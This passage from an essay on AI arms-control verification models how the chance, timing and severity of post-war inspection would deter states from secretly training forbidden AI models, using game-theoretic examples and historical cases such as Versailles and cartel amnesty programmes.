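The model is less reassuring in a war. Aumann and Lindell build the check into the computation, so it always happens and there is no long delay (q and d are both 1). During a break, neither side can count on a certain or prompt check. They also stress that a party willing to take the risk may cheat successfully. A company might accept this for a commercial computation, but a country that loses a war gains little from learning later how its enemy cheated.

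To deter cheating, exposure must also harm the cheater. Aumann and Lindell have in mind companies, institutions and people who would be badly harmed by embarrassment. A state at war has little goodwill to lose with its enemy, so it will worry mainly about how neutral countries and its own allies react. In Aumann and Lindell's original model, the honest party knows that the other has cheated but can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* solves this by giving the honest party a certificate that it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about that party's own data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that the fear of public humiliation would make even a small deterrence factor enough.

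Two conflicting log roots signed by the same state would be similarly strong proof in an AI case. A failed replay would be much weaker, because a cheat could plausibly blame a malfunction. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for an agreed series of investigations that ends with a clear finding of error or intent.

### A penalty that may come too late

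Delay matters more for AI than for most weapons because AI improves so quickly. One measure of progress is the length of task an AI system can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in May 2026, and the AI company Anthropic, in June, both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, if the best systems could handle one-day tasks when the inspectors left, the best systems could handle roughly 17-day tasks when the inspectors returned 500 days later. A war might slow this trend by cutting off chips and electricity.

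At that pace, AI systems with a four-month lead can complete tasks twice as long as a rival's systems can. A state that finished a forbidden model in the war's third month could use it for more than a year before any inspector arrived. The inspectors could demand that the state delete the model, but they couldn't take back the weapons it had helped design or remove what smaller, permitted models had learned from it.

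Rapid progress could also make the forbidden model obsolete before the war ended. Cheating would then gain the state less, unless it had already found a lasting use for the model. But the penalty may shrink too, because few governments would endanger a new peace over an outdated model.

Expectations about AI can weaken deterrence too. Leaders who believe it will transform world politics within two years may care little about a penalty that would come after that. If d fell from 0.75 to 0.25, the expected loss would drop from 2.4 to 0.8.

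### Why the records may still help

#### Reassuring a rival

Some states would prefer that neither side race, but would race anyway because they fear that the other side is cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage.

A state might assign a value of 4 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing while its rival holds back, 2 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. If r is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4r on average, and racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), or r + 2. The state will hold back if r is above two-thirds.

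Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is cheating. Then r is 60%, and it races. If it believes that the prospect of inspection would deter a quarter of would-be cheats, the chance of cheating falls to 30%, r rises to 70%, and it holds back. So a threat that stops only some cheats can prevent a race. The daily hashes help provide this reassurance only if the rival believes that publishing a false history is risky, because a cheat can publish hashes too.

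#### Restraining officials

A leader who expects to win may ignore the prospect of inspection, but the engineers who would have to falsify the logs can't be sure that the leader will protect them. From 1961, a West German office in Salzgitter recorded killings and other abuses in East Germany so that courts could one day try the people responsible. East Germany repeatedly demanded that the office close, and prosecutors used its files after reunification in 1990. Nobody has established how many abuses the office prevented.

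Officials can also expose a violation themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology but depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A record system increases the number of people involved because someone has to keep inventing job records that match the power readings, but a small team at an unlogged site doesn't have to do this.

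#### Making peace easier

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rivals may fight even when both would gain from a deal, because they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or can't trust each other to keep the bargain. A side that suspects the other will use a ceasefire to finish a secret AI model has a reason to keep fighting. Before signing anything, a state with trustworthy records could offer to open those from a few randomly chosen days. This would risk immediate exposure for a state that had cheated but do little harm to an honest one. Iraq's main claim before the 2003 invasion, that it had no weapons of mass destruction, was true, but it had no comparable proof to offer.

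### Reasons to keep fighting

A state that has cheated also has a reason to delay peace. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that leaders who expect severe punishment even after a modest defeat may gamble on an unlikely victory, because a heavier defeat would leave them little worse off.

If the example state accepts a ceasefire with immediate inspection, it faces an expected loss of 8. If another year of war would give it a 25% chance of a victory that keeps the inspectors out, fighting on reduces that expected loss by 2. For most governments, this reduction would be small compared with the harm from another year of war, but it might matter when the decision is close. If the penalty were 40 instead of 10, the reduction would be 8. A heavier penalty therefore deters cheating more strongly, but it also gives a state that has already cheated more reason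 to keep fighting.

A cheat can also use the time between a ceasefire and the inspectors' arrival. The Versailles Treaty took effect almost seven months after Germany signed it. Burns and Urquidi report that the Allies had no inspection system in Germany during that time. The Allies could not prevent hundreds of thousands of weapons from falling into civilian hands, or check Germany's claims to have destroyed others. An AI ceasefire should therefore let neutral observers seal the archives on the first day, even if negotiators need months to agree on the inspection.

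Punishing the loss of an archive is a poor substitute for sealing it. If destroying the records cuts the chance of detection from 80% to 30%, the penalty for an unexplained loss must exceed about 7 units to make a cheating state better off keeping them. That penalty is nearly as severe as the one for cheating, and innocent states would sometimes suffer it.

#### Amnesty for disclosure

A reduced penalty for states that confess could weaken both incentives. Competition authorities use a similar method against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. In 1993, the US Justice Department guaranteed immunity to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each cartel member fears that another will confess first. A state has no partner that could confess before it does, but each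 of its officials has colleagues who could, so the treaty could also protect the first official to disclose a violation.

The discount for confessing has to be small, because a state will take it into account when it first decides whether to cheat. When inspection is about to begin, a guilty state facing an expected loss of 8 will confess if the reduced penalty is 7. At q = 0.4, this lowers the expected loss at the time of the first decision from 2.4 to 2.1 (0.4 × 0.75 × 7). If the milder terms make the state readier to accept inspection, and q rises to 0.5, the expected loss becomes 2.6 and deterrence is slightly stronger than without an amnesty. If the reduced penalty were only 3, the expected loss would be 2.25 even if inspection were certain.

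An amnesty should therefore spare individual officials from prosecution but still penalize the state. The state would have to disclose the whole violation before the inspectors chose their samples, then delete the model and accept extra inspections. Any later evidence that it had left something out would void the amnesty. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission similarly required full disclosure of politically motivated crimes, and it refused most of the roughly 7,000 amnesty applications it received.

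### When deterrence is plausible

The table applies the model to four situations, with a penalty of 10 in each. The probabilities are illustrative, and moderate changes to them could reverse the order of the last two rows, but both would still be well below the first two.

| Situation | q | p | d | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, limited conflict, with false logs at a declared site | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 7.7 |
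| Long war, with false logs at a declared site | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Long war, with a run at a hidden site | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| War for survival, with a model that might decide it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Deterrence is most plausible in a limited conflict that both governments expect to survive, because they will need trade, loans or sanctions relief from other countries afterwards and would gain only a modest advantage from a forbidden model. It is also more plausible if a government has no hidden stock of chips, because cheating would then require falsifying the records of a site that inspectors know well.

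Negotiators can improve the odds before a war by making the penalty a benefit that other countries withhold. Keeping troops in the Rhineland put pressure on Germany because the Allies only had to stay where they were. An AI treaty could similarly delay sanctions relief or the return of frozen assets until neutral inspectors finished their work. That would raise q, because the state would want the inspection. It would also make L more credible, since no government would have to organise a new punishment after an exhausting war. The countries holding the benefits would still have to stay united, which the Allies failed to do.

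In a war for national survival, the prospect of later inspection is unlikely to deter cheating. A government that expects defeat to end its rule has little reason to fear a later penalty, and victory may let it keep inspectors out permanently. Its rival would have to plan for possible cheating, even if the government's published hashes look complete.
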